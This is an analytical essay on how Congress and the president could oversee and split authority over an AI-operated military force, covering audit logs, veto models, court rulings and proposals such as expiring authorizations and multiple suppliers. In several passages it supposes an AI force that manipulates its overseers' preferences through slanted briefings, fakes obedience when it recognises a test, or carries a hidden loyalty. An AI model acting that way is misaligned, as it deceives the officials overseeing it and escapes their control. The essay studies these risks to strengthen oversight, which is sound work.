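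People leave poor records of how they make decisions. On August 29, 2021, a US drone crew in Kabul fired on a car after analysts had watched its driver for hours and decided that he was carrying explosives. He was an aid worker, and the strike killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The Pentagon defended the strike until reporters investigated it, and admitted the mistake 19 days after the attack. An Air Force review found that the people involved had interpreted what they saw to fit what they already believed, but investigators had to rely partly on interviews with them to establish this.

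If an AI system had made the decision, it could have recorded its estimate of the likelihood of an attack throughout those hours. Investigators could then rerun the system with one detail changed, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5. For example, they could change the containers the driver had loaded into the car and see whether the system still recommended a strike. Human analysts can't repeat a decision this way because they would remember the original case. Investigators could also test the system on 1,000 other drivers.

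To see what a classified military AI did, Congress would need much more than the summaries in the House bill. Its investigators would need the exact version of the model, the sensor data it received and the instructions commanders gave it. They would also need a secure computer to run it on, engineers with access to the program, and contracts that stop the supplier from withholding the software. Toh notes that the 2026 act has intelligence agencies draft model contract terms on rights to technical data, but does not require them to use those terms.

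The executive branch could reasonably object that an enemy could use a complete log to learn how to fool the system, and that each extra copy makes theft more likely. Inspectors could address this by working inside a Pentagon building and taking nothing out, as long as they, rather than the Pentagon, chose which records to open.

Inspectors would also need to know that nobody had altered the records. Software can compute a short code, called a hash, from any file, and changing even one letter produces a different code. The Pentagon could send the GAO a hash of each hour's log as the system wrote it. The hash would reveal nothing about the program, but inspectors who opened the log a year later could compute its hash again and check that the two matched. This could work even for waived programs, whose contents only a few members of Congress may see.

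No staff could read every decision in the log. If inspectors checked 300 decisions at random and found none unlawful, they could be about 95 percent confident that fewer than 1 percent of all decisions were unlawful. In a force that made 100,000 decisions a day, nearly 1,000 a day could still be unlawful. Random checks would catch common faults but probably miss a single illegal order. To find one, inspectors would have to search the whole log for particular events, such as a commander switching off a legal check or sending machines into an American city.

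A hash also cannot reveal a decision that the system never recorded. Inspectors would have to compare the log with other evidence, such as fuel use, flight tracks and ammunition records. If a depot issued 412 missiles and 30 came back, the log should account for 382 launches or losses.

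## Do several civilian masters give more control over an AI force, or less?

Congress could learn from a complete log what an AI-operated force had done, but not whose wishes the force should have followed. When the president and Congress disagree, that depends on how they share authority. People who argue about divided control often treat three different arrangements as one.

### Three ways to share authority

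In the loosest arrangement, either principal can command the force alone, just as either spouse can usually empty a joint bank account. The force would respond to both the president and Congress, but the public would get little protection because either one could misuse the force without the other's consent. If their orders conflicted, the force would have to follow the latest one or choose between them.

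A stricter arrangement gives each principal a veto, so the force acts only when both consent. Letting either principal switch the force off has the same effect, as long as neither can switch it back on alone.

The principals can also control separate domains, as in Harnly's A-10 case, where Congress alone controlled the money. This arrangement is weakest when it is unclear which domain a decision falls in. A software update that lets existing drones choose their own targets could count as new equipment, which Congress controls, or as a new tactic, which the president controls. If the software itself had to classify the update, its classification would determine which branch controls it.

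American law mostly lets Congress and the president block each other on some decisions and act alone on others. A new statute needs both, unless two-thirds of each chamber overrides a veto, while the president alone commands units in the field.

### The gap between 2 and 8

Political scientists study vetoes with a simple model that represents each principal's preferred policy as a point on a line. Suppose 0 means that an AI-operated force may fire on mere suspicion and 10 means that it may never fire. The president wants 2, Congress wants 8, and each prefers points closer to its own. The force picks a point first, and overturning its choice takes a new law that both principals must accept.

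Suppose the force picks 5. The president would prefer a lower number and Congress a higher one, but Congress would refuse to lower it and the president would veto raising it, so the choice stands. Any choice from 2 to 8 would stand in the same way, which gives the force 6 points of discretion. If it picked 9, both principals would prefer 8 and would agree to reverse the choice. A force aiming for 10 would therefore do best to pick 8.

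Discretion shrinks as the principals' preferences get closer. If the president wants 4 and Congress wants 6, it falls to 2 points, and if both want 5, it disappears.

*Who Controls the Bureaucracy?* (Hammond and Knott 1996) develops a fuller version of the model for American government agencies. John Ferejohn and Charles Shipan had published a related model in 1990. *Political Institutions and Bureaucratic Autonomy in the U.S. Regulatory Policy Process* (Kim 2005) explains that Hammond and Knott include the two chambers of Congress, its committees, the president's veto and the courts. Adding another principal does not always add discretion. If the Senate wants 8 and the House wants 6, the range is still 2 to 8, because the House sits between the other two. If the House wants 9, the range grows from 6 points to 7. The power to override vetoes can narrow the range. With the House back at 6,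 if two-thirds of each chamber wanted at least 4, they could overturn anything lower without the president, which would leave a range of 4 to 8.

Judges can use the same gap. Tsebelis (2000), in *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis*, argues that courts interpret statutes more freely when many politicians would have to agree to correct them. If a judge read a vague law as requiring 7, the president could not get Congress to overrule that reading. If the force obeyed, it would lose some of its discretion to the judge.

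Kim tested the model on workplace safety inspections. Enforcement moved in the same general direction as the politicians, but inspectors' independent choices depended on how far apart the politicians were. In research Kim describes, David Epstein and Sharyn O'Halloran reach nearly the opposite conclusion. They argue that Congress writes more detailed laws when it disagrees with the president, which leaves agencies less discretion.

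Tsebelis reconciles the two findings by distinguishing between writing a law and correcting it later. Politicians who expect trouble correcting an agency later try to constrain it in advance with detailed rules. If so, the gap in control should be widest where such rules are hard to write, as they are for how an army fights.

### What happens when the principals can't agree

In the model, the force acts first and the two principals must agree to stop it, so either one can let it continue by refusing. If the force instead had to wait for both principals' consent, either one could keep it from acting.

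Suppose restrictions on an AI force run from 0 (free to fire) to 10 (locked), and Congress and the president must both agree to any change. Congress wants 8 and the president wants 2. If the force starts at 10, Congress will accept anything down to 6, which is as far from 8 as 10 is. The president will take whatever Congress allows, so they will settle between 6 and 8. If the force starts at 0, the president will accept nothing above 4, so they will settle between 2 and 4. The results differ only because of the starting point, since each principal has the same preferences and veto in both cases.

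Dividing authority therefore gives civilians more control over what a force may begin and less over what it is already doing. Trenchard and Brutus worried mostly about rulers starting military action, and Huntington about officers whom nobody could correct, so both sides can be right. Civilian control over robots patrolling a city depends heavily on whether the patrols end unless both branches renew them or continue until both agree to end them.

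The model leaves out many of the tools politicians have. Caughey, Chatfield and Cohon (2019), in *Defining, Mapping, and Measuring Bureaucratic Autonomy*, point out that politicians in most such models can only accept or reverse a decision, while real politicians can also delay, amend and punish. For example, Congress can cut a travel budget without passing a law about targeting. Acs (2019), in *Congress and Administrative Policymaking*, notes that Congress has turned to funding and oversight because it can rarely overturn an agency's decision by statute when the president objects.

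### An obedient force and a force with its own aims

Caughey and colleagues also distinguish discretion from autonomy. Discretion is how much leeway an agent has, while autonomy also requires goals of its own. Army officers in the 1960s had both leeway and their own goals, but an AI-operated force might have only the leeway.

A force with no aims of its own would not play the president and Congress off against each other, but someone would still have to choose its position within the 6-point gap between them. By default the executive would choose, because its officials would write the daily instructions, select the training data and supply the intelligence reports. The force would settle at 2, and Congress could not move it without the president's signature or a two-thirds vote.

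The president could also influence the people who remained. Prato and Turner's *The institutional foundations of the power to persuade* models a president who shapes what subordinates know, through both legitimate channels and covert, illegitimate ones. Misleading a few commanders and falsifying the software's data feeds would probably be easier than misleading a large staff whose members talk to one another.

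An AI force with aims of its own could use the gap between what Congress and the president want, as officers have. If it wanted 7, it could choose 7, and the president could do nothing about it without Congress. If it also briefed both branches, it might widen the gap by stressing civilian deaths to Congress and enemy attacks to the president. Once Congress wanted 9 and the president wanted 1, the force's discretion would have grown from 6 points to 8 without it disobeying anyone.

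The two kinds of force can be hard to tell apart. Caughey and colleagues note that a perfectly responsive agent that nobody ever punishes looks the same as an independent one that nobody can punish. For example, a force at 2 might be obeying the president or following its own preference.

Testers could change the president's instructions in a simulation to see whether the force obeys. They would learn more from changes that widened the president's disagreement with Congress than from changes that narrowed it. If the president moved from 2 to 4, an obedient force would move to 4, but so would a force that wanted 2, because the president and Congress would otherwise agree to overrule it. If the president moved from 2 to 1, only the obedient force would follow, because the president and Congress would not agree to overrule a force that stayed at 2. A force that recognized the test might still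 fake obedience.

### When each overseer waits for the other

Civilians can lose control even when they want the same thing. Economists call it common agency when several principals separately reward or punish one agent. Gailmard (2009), in *Multiple Principals and Oversight of Bureaucratic Policy-Making*, credits Douglas Bernheim and Michael Whinston with starting the study of incentives in such cases. Avinash Dixit later used the idea to explain why public agencies usually offer weak financial rewards for good work.

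Gailmard's model has two congressional overseers who both value the same project. Either can pay for an audit, and both learn the result. Suppose an audit costs 5 and is worth 4 to each of them. A single overseer with both their interests would gain 8 and so would pay for it. With two overseers, each would have to spend 5 to gain 4, so neither orders the audit. If one of them could also get publicity worth 2, that overseer would gain 6 and order it. This suggests that committees will look most closely at projects that attract publicity.

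In Gailmard's model, better audits can leave the overseers worse off, because each then has more reason to let the other do the auditing.

Two overseers also lose more effort than one when they don't know how hard a job is. Suppose an ideal contract would get 10 units of effort from a company building military software. Only the company knows how hard the job is, and it may exaggerate. To avoid overpaying, a single overseer demands less and gets, say, 8. Two overseers each make a similar cut, ignoring the loss to the other, and under a simple version of Gailmard's formula they get 6. If an audit reveals how hard the job is, two overseers can get the full 10, just as one could.

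This last result depends on an agent that dislikes effort, so it applies to the companies that build and maintain the software, not to the software itself. The problem with audits comes from the overseers, so it would apply to any AI-operated force. A thorough test of a targeting model might take engineers months, and all six committees with a claim to oversee the model would benefit from the test, whichever one paid for it.

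Evidence from civilian agencies supports the same conclusion. Clinton et al. (2014) surveyed nearly 2,000 federal executives in 128 agencies and bureaus, and found that Congress had less influence relative to the White House when more committees were involved. Gibson (2017), in *Multiple Principals and the (Lack of) Intelligence Oversight*, argues that adding overseers leads each to neglect the job and lets intelligence agencies "forum shop" for the one they like best. These findings support having fewer overseers within Congress, but not leaving oversight to the president alone, since the president runs the agencies being overseen.

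### The arithmetic of two approvals

A veto also protects against mistakes and abuse. Suppose, for illustration, that each of two approvers wrongly consents to 2 percent of improper orders and wrongly refuses 5 percent of proper ones. If both must consent and their errors are independent, only 0.04 percent of improper orders get through (2 percent of 2 percent). But 9.75 percent of proper orders are blocked, because both approvers consent to only 90.25 percent of them (95 percent of 95 percent).

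For 10,000 improper orders and 10,000 proper ones, the arrangements compare as follows:

| Arrangement | Improper orders that get through | Proper orders that fail |
|---|---|---|
| One approver, or separate domains with one approver each | 200 | 500 |
| Both must approve | 4 | 975 |
| Either may approve | 396 | 25 |

Requiring both approvals cuts improper orders by a factor of 50 but nearly doubles the number of proper orders that fail. That is a good trade for mass arrests, which can usually wait for a second request, but it would be a terrible one for a ship's missile defenses.

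A second approval helps mainly because it is independent of the first, and shared party loyalty can remove that independence. If the second approver belongs to the president's party and copies the first approver's answer nine times out of ten, about 180 improper orders get through instead of 4. If the second approver always copies the first, the number returns to 200, and the second approval adds no protection. Tsebelis likewise counts one veto, not three, when a single disciplined party holds the presidency and both chambers. American parties have seldom been that disciplined, but one party has held all three about a third of the time since 1969.

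The averages also don't show which orders get through. Loyalty would matter most for orders such as sending robots against the other party's rally, so two approvers from the president's party might catch nearly every honest mistake and still approve the most dangerous order.

An approver from the rival party would be more independent but might refuse orders for partisan reasons. If that approver refused 30 percent of proper orders, about a third of proper orders would fail overall.

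Approvers from different parties can still make the same mistake. Both may read the same false intelligence report or ask the same AI model for advice. Each may also check less carefully because the other is checking, as in Gailmard's model. If less careful checking raised each approver's rate of wrongful consent from 2 percent to 15 percent, 2.25 percent of improper orders would get past both, slightly more than the 2 percent that would get past one careful approver.

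### What AI models do with conflicting orders

In an early test of how AI models handle several principals, *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gave 26 models requests from simulated users of different rank, such as a chief executive who wanted to halt a project and an engineer who wanted to continue it. The models were supposed to follow the higher-ranking user when requests conflicted. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol carried out its instructions correctly 94.2 percent of the time when requests were compatible and 86.8 percent when they conflicted. GLM-5.3, the best model overall, dropped only 3 percentage points.

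Those tests supplied a ranking, which the president and Congress lack. A statute that Congress has the power to pass outranks a president's order, but a letter from a committee chair does not. Better models will probably make fewer mistakes in applying a ranking, but they can't settle one that the law leaves open. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a survey of the field, treats the question of whose interests come first as partly a choice about governance, not just a technical problem.

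Yang and colleagues suggest that without an explicit rule, models may favor whoever writes most forcefully or appears most often. In a military system, that would usually be the executive, which might send thousands of instructions a day while Congress passes one defense act a year.

An agent could try to combine its principals' wishes instead of choosing between them. If the president wants 2 and Congress wants 8, it might take the average, 5. But Congress could then claim to want 10, which would raise the average to 6, and the president could claim to want 0, which would bring it back to 5. Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020) note in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* that theorems about voting apply to such agents, so principals may have reason to misstate what they want. In a follow-up, Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020) find that people reveal their real preferences if they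 first have to earn enough of the rewards through their own work. The nearest equivalent for Congress may be spending, since a member who votes for a costly safeguard gives up something else to get it.

*Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) shows that a fixed compromise can be worse for both principals when they disagree about facts. In its example, Alice is 90 percent sure that a cake will be red, and Bob is 90 percent sure that it will be green. Each values half the cake at 20 and the whole cake at 30. If the agent promises the whole cake to whoever turns out to be right, each expects 27, which is more than the 20 each would get from a guaranteed half. More generally, the agent should give more weight over time to the principal whose predictions come true.

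Suppose the president thinks there is an 80 percent chance that bombing will bring an enemy to negotiate within 60 days, and Congress thinks the chance is 20 percent. An agent that began by weighting their wishes equally, then shifted weight toward the better forecaster, would give the president's wishes 80 percent of the weight if talks began and 20 percent if they did not. Both branches might accept this in advance, since each would expect to gain weight. But the Constitution does not assign war powers by forecasting skill, and the president's own officials would report whether talks had begun.

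Someone could also deceive a force that waits for two approvals by falsely telling it that Congress had consented. Yang and colleagues tested something similar by having simulated users ask for confidential records, sometimes with fake claims of authorization. Claude Sonnet 5's score for protecting the records fell from 99.7 in the first round of conversation to 91.1 by the tenth. They recommend checking authorization outside the model. For a military force, that could mean a separate device that releases the weapons only after verifying a code from each branch, no matter what officials tell the model.

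## Ways to split authority over an AI-operated force

If weapons fired only after receiving a code from each branch, someone in Congress would have to hold Congress's code. Two Supreme Court decisions from the 1980s probably rule out the obvious candidates, party leaders and the armed services committees. The decisions still allow Congress to set strict conditions before a force enters service.

### Why Congress probably cannot hold a key

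Jagdish Chadha, a student from Kenya, stayed in the United States after his visa expired in 1972. An immigration judge suspended his deportation, but the law let either chamber of Congress reverse such decisions by itself. In December 1975 the House reversed this one and five others without debate or a recorded vote, on a resolution its members had not seen in print. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down this power because Congress must pass a law to overrule an official in this way. A committee that withheld its code from a fleet would also be overruling the executive without passing a law.

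In his separate opinion in *INS v. Chadha* (1983), Justice Powell noted that Congress had put legislative vetoes into "literally hundreds" of statutes since the 1930s. The War Powers Resolution of 1973 contains one that lets the two chambers order troops home by a resolution the president cannot veto. Most lawyers think this provision is no longer valid.

Congress could try giving the key to an official it trusts, but the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986) is an obstacle. A 1985 law let the comptroller general, who heads the Government Accountability Office (GAO), determine budget cuts that the president then had to order. Only Congress can remove the comptroller general. The Court reasoned that officers obey whoever can fire them, so Congress was in effect carrying out the law itself. In 1991, the Court also struck down a board of nine members of Congress who could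 veto decisions about Washington's airports.

The GAO can therefore inspect a drone's records but probably can't hold the power to stop it. Even a law that froze funds for a system until the GAO certified the system's logs might be open to challenge, because the certification would bind the executive. A law could more safely require the secretary of defense to deliver the logs and the GAO to tell Congress if any were missing.

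The Supreme Court would not let one chamber of Congress decide a student's deportation, so it seems unlikely to let a committee share command of an army. However, none of these cases involved the military, and Congress could argue that its war powers entitle it to a larger role.

Conditions set in advance are much safer legally. A footnote in *Chadha* places "durational limits on authorizations and formal reporting requirements" well within Congress's power. Another quotes Madison's 1787 prediction that lawmakers with doubts about a law would make it expire, so that it would need "renewal instead of repeal".

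The main schemes for an AI-operated force give power to different people and guard against different abuses:

| Scheme | Who would hold the power | Main abuse it guards against | Cost in speed | Who has proposed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authorizations that expire | Both chambers and the president, at each renewal | A deployment that never ends | None before the deadline | Madison foresaw it for laws in general |
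| Approval of training rules | Congress, by statute | Software that puts the president above the law | Months before fielding | O'Keefe and colleagues raise approval of individual systems as a question |
| Separate builders, testers and commanders | Different agencies or teams | Secret changes to the software | Slower updates | Forethought, for teams inside AI companies |
| Command spread among officers | Many officers, each with a few machines | One person using the whole force | Seconds or minutes per order | Forethought |
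| Automatic compliance and reports | Judges; committees would only receive information | Delay and concealment | Little, unless a judge is wrong | O'Keefe and colleagues, as questions |
| Several suppliers | Competing companies | A hidden loyalty to one company's leaders | Little in battle | Forethought |
| Human units for domestic use | Soldiers and their officers | Machines attacking citizens | Hours or days to assemble troops | Forethought, tentatively |

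### Authorizations that expire

Suppose a law allowed AI-operated patrols in American cities for 60 days at a time. To continue them after that, the president would need a new law, which takes a majority in both chambers and usually 60 votes in the Senate. If the law had no expiry date, Congress would need two-thirds of each chamber to stop the patrols over a veto, so the president could continue them with the support of 34 senators. The two-year limit on army appropriations works on the same principle.

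Expiry dates sometimes work. In March 2020 three federal surveillance powers lapsed because Congress and the president could not agree on a renewal. But the law let agents keep using those powers in investigations that had begun before the deadline. A similar exception for deployments already under way would defeat the purpose of putting an expiry date on the authority to use an AI-operated force.

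Presidents can also ignore or reinterpret a deadline. Owens and Poulson (2026) argue in *Putting Power Into the War Powers Act* that the Iran war again exposed the limits of the law's 60-day deadline. In *How Congress Can End Trump's Iran War and Prevent the Next One*, Finucane and Bridgeman (2026) accuse the president of defying Congress and urge lawmakers to act more firmly.

The 60-day limit doesn't stop funding, so an expiry date would be stronger if the funds ended too. In late 1993, after 18 Americans died in a battle in Mogadishu, Congress cut off most funding for the Somalia mission from the end of March 1994, and nearly all the troops had left by then. This was an easy test of a funding cutoff, though, because President Clinton had already chosen that date for withdrawal.

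Expiry also gives power to a minority, because forty-one senators could block a renewal to win an unrelated concession. An enemy could also wait for the deadline. Congress could reduce the first problem by guaranteeing each renewal a prompt vote that senators cannot filibuster. It could reduce the second by applying the deadline only to domestic deployments and new campaigns, so that authority for air defenses would not lapse.

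### Approving the rules a system learns

AI companies train their models on documents, often called model specs, that describe how the models should behave. For military systems, Forethought wants developers to share the full document with legislators from all major parties and publish a censored version. This would let Congress object before a system entered service. O'Keefe and colleagues ask whether Congress should have to approve each system for particular functions.

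After *Chadha*, a committee can't approve the Pentagon's rules on Congress's behalf. Congress could write the main rules into a statute, or provide that the Pentagon's rules take effect only when a new law approves them. A weaker option would let the rules take effect after a waiting period unless Congress passed a law blocking them.

Arms exports show how little the weaker option can achieve. Presidents must notify Congress before large sales, and Congress can block a sale by passing a joint resolution. In 2019 both chambers passed resolutions to block sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, but President Trump vetoed them and the Senate failed to override him. His administration had already declared an emergency to skip the required waiting period. Congress has never stopped an arms sale by passing such a resolution.

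Requiring congressional approval would be a stronger check but a slow one, and Congress could not sensibly vote on every change to a document hundreds of pages long. It would do better to approve only a page or two on whom the system obeys when orders conflict and what it may do inside the United States. The Pentagon could then change the rest, such as how a drone avoids jamming, without a vote. Someone would still have to check that training had made the system follow the document.

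### Building, testing and commanding in separate hands

Congress tried splitting authority over the atomic bomb. *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025) describes how a 1946 law moved the bombs from the Army to the Atomic Energy Commission, a board of five civilians. The military could have a bomb only when the president told the commission to hand one over. In 1948 Defense Secretary James Forrestal wanted the military to hold the bombs, but President Truman refused, saying he did not want "some dashing lieutenant colonel" deciding when to drop one.

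The separation did not last. Over the next two decades, presidents gave the military nearly all the weapons, mainly because bombs in civilian storage took too long to use. An AI-operated force would face similar pressure. If an enemy found a way to jam its drones, commanders would not want to wait days for another agency to test the repair. A fast route for urgent fixes would help, as long as nobody could use it to change whom the system obeys.

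Forethought recommends a similar division inside AI companies, with different human teams controlling different stages of development and several people reviewing the code. This would make it harder for one executive to build a hidden loyalty into an AI. It would do much less against a president with the power to appoint the heads of every agency involved, who could choose allies; Truman, for instance, appointed all five atomic commissioners.

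Congress could forbid the president to dismiss the testers without good cause, but since 2020 the Supreme Court has been narrowing Congress's power to impose such limits. For this reason, O'Keefe and colleagues list the independence of oversight bodies among their open questions.

Command can also be split. Forethought suggests giving each lower-ranking officer a small group of autonomous weapons, so that a general could use a large number only by going through those officers. If each officer had 50 drones, a fleet of 10,000 would need 200 officers. The president could replace those who refused, but would have to do it many times, and people would notice. However, 200 small groups may fight less well together than one large swarm.

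Under Forethought's alternative, the swarm would keep the military advantage of acting as one, but it would take orders only when several people approved them. Larger changes of aim would need more approvers, and a court could perhaps veto unlawful orders. But this gives the president's subordinates a veto over the commander in chief, which courts might well reject. The arrangement with 200 officers is easier to defend legally, because Congress has always had a say in how the forces are organized.

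Forethought also wants autonomous weapons to have a remote off-switch that does not depend on the AI's judgment. But a president who alone controlled every switch could shut down the units whose officers refused to join an illegal operation and leave loyal units running.

### Judges and committees

Judges could hold a veto more easily than Congress, because they already approve searches and arrests. Since 1978 the government has generally needed an order from a special court to wiretap suspected spies inside the United States. In an emergency, the attorney general can start the wiretap first but must apply to the court within seven days. Congress could require similar approval before AI-operated units detained people or stayed in an American city for more than a few days. Judges would be far less willing, and perhaps unable, to approve operations abroad.

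Such a court could become a formality. The wiretap court usually hears only from the government, and for decades it approved more than 99 percent of applications, though it had the government revise some of them first. A court for domestic deployments would be a better check if it also heard from the state or city concerned, since the deployments would rarely need to be kept secret.

Building a system to accept court orders directly would not take away any of the president's lawful power, because the president already has to obey valid orders. But appeals courts would need to be ready to correct a mistaken order within hours.

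Automatic reporting to Congress also looks lawful. O'Keefe and colleagues ask whether government AI could send real-time updates to designated committees, or a separate AI could audit that AI without revealing secrets. If a committee learned within an hour that robots had entered a city, it could hold a hearing or start drafting a bill the same day, but it could not order the robots out.

Automatic compliance with congressional subpoenas would be harder to defend, because presidents can claim that some records are privileged. A system that handed over the records immediately would leave no time for a court to consider the claim. Congress could instead require the system to hold the records for, say, five days and then release them unless a judge intervened, so that the president, rather than Congress, would have to go to court.

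### Several suppliers

Forethought proposes buying autonomous weapons from several companies, so that no single company could take over the force through a hidden loyalty. The companies would also have to use AI from different developers, because otherwise one developer's model could corrupt all their products.

Buying from more suppliers makes it less likely that the whole force is corrupt but more likely that part of it is. Suppose each supplier has a 1 percent chance of hiding a loyalty in its machines, independently of the others. With one supplier, there is a 1 percent chance that the whole force is corrupt. With ten equal suppliers, that chance is almost zero, but the chance that at least one supplier is corrupt rises to 9.6 percent. That supplier would control a tenth of the force, which Tom Davidson thinks could be enough for a coup if the rest did nothing. Ten suppliers are therefore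 safer than one only if the other nine-tenths of the force could respond on lawful orders.

Congress clearly has the power to require more than one supplier, but a second one is expensive. For years Congress paid for an alternative engine for the F-35 fighter against the Pentagon's wishes, then gave up in 2011 after the government had spent about $3 billion. Having several suppliers would also do little to restrain a president who lawfully commanded all the machines.

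### Soldiers and states as a counterweight

Forethought tentatively suggests that fully autonomous weapons should never fire on citizens at home. They could fight abroad, or against foreign invaders and hostile AI systems, but only the human army could put down a domestic uprising. Human soldiers may hesitate to fire on fellow citizens, and the rule would preserve that hesitation where it seems to matter most. The country would have to keep paying and training enough soldiers to put down an uprising, even if one never came. Those soldiers might also lose a battle against the autonomous weapons, so the rule would depend on the weapons obeying it.

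States could be another counterweight. Federal law lets them keep defense forces, separate from the National Guard, that the president cannot call up. Around 20 states have one, mostly small and used for disasters. A state would probably need Congress's consent to keep a robot battalion, since the Constitution bars states from keeping troops in peacetime without it. That requirement may be a good thing, because a governor with 5,000 armed robots could threaten the people of the state.

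Forces that rival the regular army can also make a country less stable. In a 2018 study, the political scientist Erica De Bruin found that such forces made coups more likely to fail, but that creating a new one raised the risk of an attempt.

Giving governors a veto might be safer than giving them an army. In 1985 the governors of California and Maine refused to send Guard members to train in Honduras, using a power Congress had given them. Congress narrowed that power the next year, and the Supreme Court upheld the change in 1990. Congress could similarly require a governor's consent before AI-operated units policed a state. The requirement would need exceptions for invasion and for governors who defy federal law, as several did over school desegregation. Its legality is uncertain, because a president might object that it gives someone outside the federal government control of federal forces.

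### Germany's parliamentary army

Germany gives its parliament, the Bundestag, more direct control over deployments than Congress has in practice. In 1994 the Federal Constitutional Court ruled that the government needs the Bundestag's approval, normally in advance, to send armed forces into operations abroad. Under a 2005 law, each request must state the mission, the area, the maximum number of soldiers, the cost and how long the operation will last. The Bundestag can accept or reject a request but not amend it, and it can later withdraw its consent. Most approvals last about a year, after which the government needs new approval to continue the operation.

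In an emergency, the German government can deploy forces first and ask parliament for approval afterward. In 2011 German forces flew into Libya and evacuated civilians in a single day. Germany's Constitutional Court held in 2015 that the government had not needed approval afterward, because the operation was already over. An AI-operated force could complete many more operations before a parliament had time to meet.

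The Bundestag has never refused a government's request to deploy troops, partly because governments ask only for what they can get. In November 2001 Chancellor Gerhard Schröder had to tie a counterterrorism deployment that included Afghanistan to a vote of confidence, which he won with two votes to spare. As in Britain, the cabinet depends on a parliamentary majority, so it usually controls the votes it needs. An American Congress controlled by the president's opponents would probably refuse more often, which would make the check stronger and deadlock more common.

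Congress could copy much of this by forbidding any spending on AI-operated deployments abroad until a new law authorized each one. Every approval would pass both chambers and go to the president, as *Chadha* requires. The president would probably argue that the rule interfered with command, and that argument would be strongest if the country were under attack.

The Bundestag also elects a parliamentary commissioner for the armed forces to a five-year term. Any soldier can write to the commissioner without going through a superior, and the commissioner can demand files and visit units unannounced. An American version could investigate and report to Congress, as the GAO does, but under *Bowsher* it could not give orders.

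Germany would have to adapt both institutions for a force without soldiers. The 2005 law defines a deployment as one in which German soldiers are taking part, or are likely to take part, in an armed operation, and a limit of 500 soldiers is a poor measure of a mission with six operators and 3,000 drones. The commissioner would also receive few letters from soldiers. The Bundestag could instead limit the number and type of machines and give the commissioner direct access to the machines' records.

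### Nuclear weapons: many hands, one decision

The American president can order the use of nuclear weapons without anyone else's agreement. Two officers must act together to launch a land-based missile, and many weapons have coded locks, but these safeguards enforce the president's decision rather than divide the authority to make it. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024), advisers can counsel the president but must then transmit and carry out the order. Officers may still refuse an illegal one.

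The president's sole authority to order a nuclear strike began as a restraint on the military. Knight-Boyle shows that the secretary of war and the Army chief of staff approved the July 1945 order to drop atomic bombs on Japan, which told the air force to drop further bombs as they became ready. On August 10, the day after the bombing of Nagasaki, the chief of staff wrote that no more should fall on Japan "without express authority from the President". The main argument for sole authority today is speed. Dumbacher explains in *Who Can Start a Nuclear War?* that a Russian missile would take about 30 minutes to arrive, and the president would have only a few minutes to decide.

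Allies have shared control of nuclear weapons in ways that let either government block their use. In 1943 the United States and Britain agreed not to use atomic bombs on anyone else without each other's consent. Truman refused to renew that promise after the war, and in 1950 he offered only to keep the British prime minister informed. But between 1959 and 1963 Britain hosted American-built Thor missiles that could be launched only if a British officer and an American officer each turned a key. The two governments could share control this way because neither commanded the other's officers. Giving the second key to a defense secretary would be a poor substitute, since the president can dismiss a secretary who refuses to turn it.

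Several bills would change the president's authority to strike first with nuclear weapons. *No one person should have unchecked power to end millions of lives* (2021), from Senator Edward Markey's office, describes a bill that Markey and Representative Ted Lieu first introduced in 2016. It would require Congress to declare war before such a strike. The 2023 version would have enforced this by cutting off federal money for the strike, according to BillTrack50's *Restricting First Use of Nuclear Weapons Act of 2023* (2023). Markey and Lieu introduced the bill again in January 2025. That May, Representative Scott Peters proposed having the defense secretary certify to Congress that a first-strike order was valid and legal. The scholars Richard Betts and Matthew Waxman have proposed that the defense secretary certify that the order is valid and the attorney general certify that it is legal, except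 during an enemy attack.

Dumbacher thinks limits on a first strike are possible but notes that few members of Congress have backed the bills. Slovic and McDermott (2026) argue in *Why Congress and senior officials must deny Trump a 'nuclear escape'* that the war with Iran has raised the risk of a president using nuclear weapons unwisely.

Knight-Boyle doubts that any of these proposals would work. An official who must approve a launch might be dead or out of reach in a crisis, and giving an unelected appointee a veto over the president is hard to reconcile with the Constitution or democracy. Knight-Boyle concludes that sole authority may be the best available system as long as nuclear weapons exist, and that only abolishing them would remove the danger.

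These objections apply much less to most of what an AI-operated force would do. An order to patrol a city for a month doesn't have to be given within 30 minutes, and waiting a day for a judge to approve it would not invite a nuclear attack. The case for a second approval is also stronger, because robots could guard a legislature or arrest its members, while a president can't govern their own country with nuclear missiles.

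The nuclear bills show a risk of emergency exceptions. According to the Office of Representative Ted Lieu's *Sen Markey, Rep. Lieu Reintroduce Bill to Require Congressional Approval* (2019), the 2019 version of the Markey–Lieu bill would have applied unless the president determined that an enemy had launched a nuclear strike first. The president, whom the bill was meant to restrain, would therefore have decided whether it applied. For an AI-operated force, Congress could instead define the exception by the type of action. The force could shoot down incoming missiles without a second approval, but nobody could send it into an American city just by declaring that an attack was under way.
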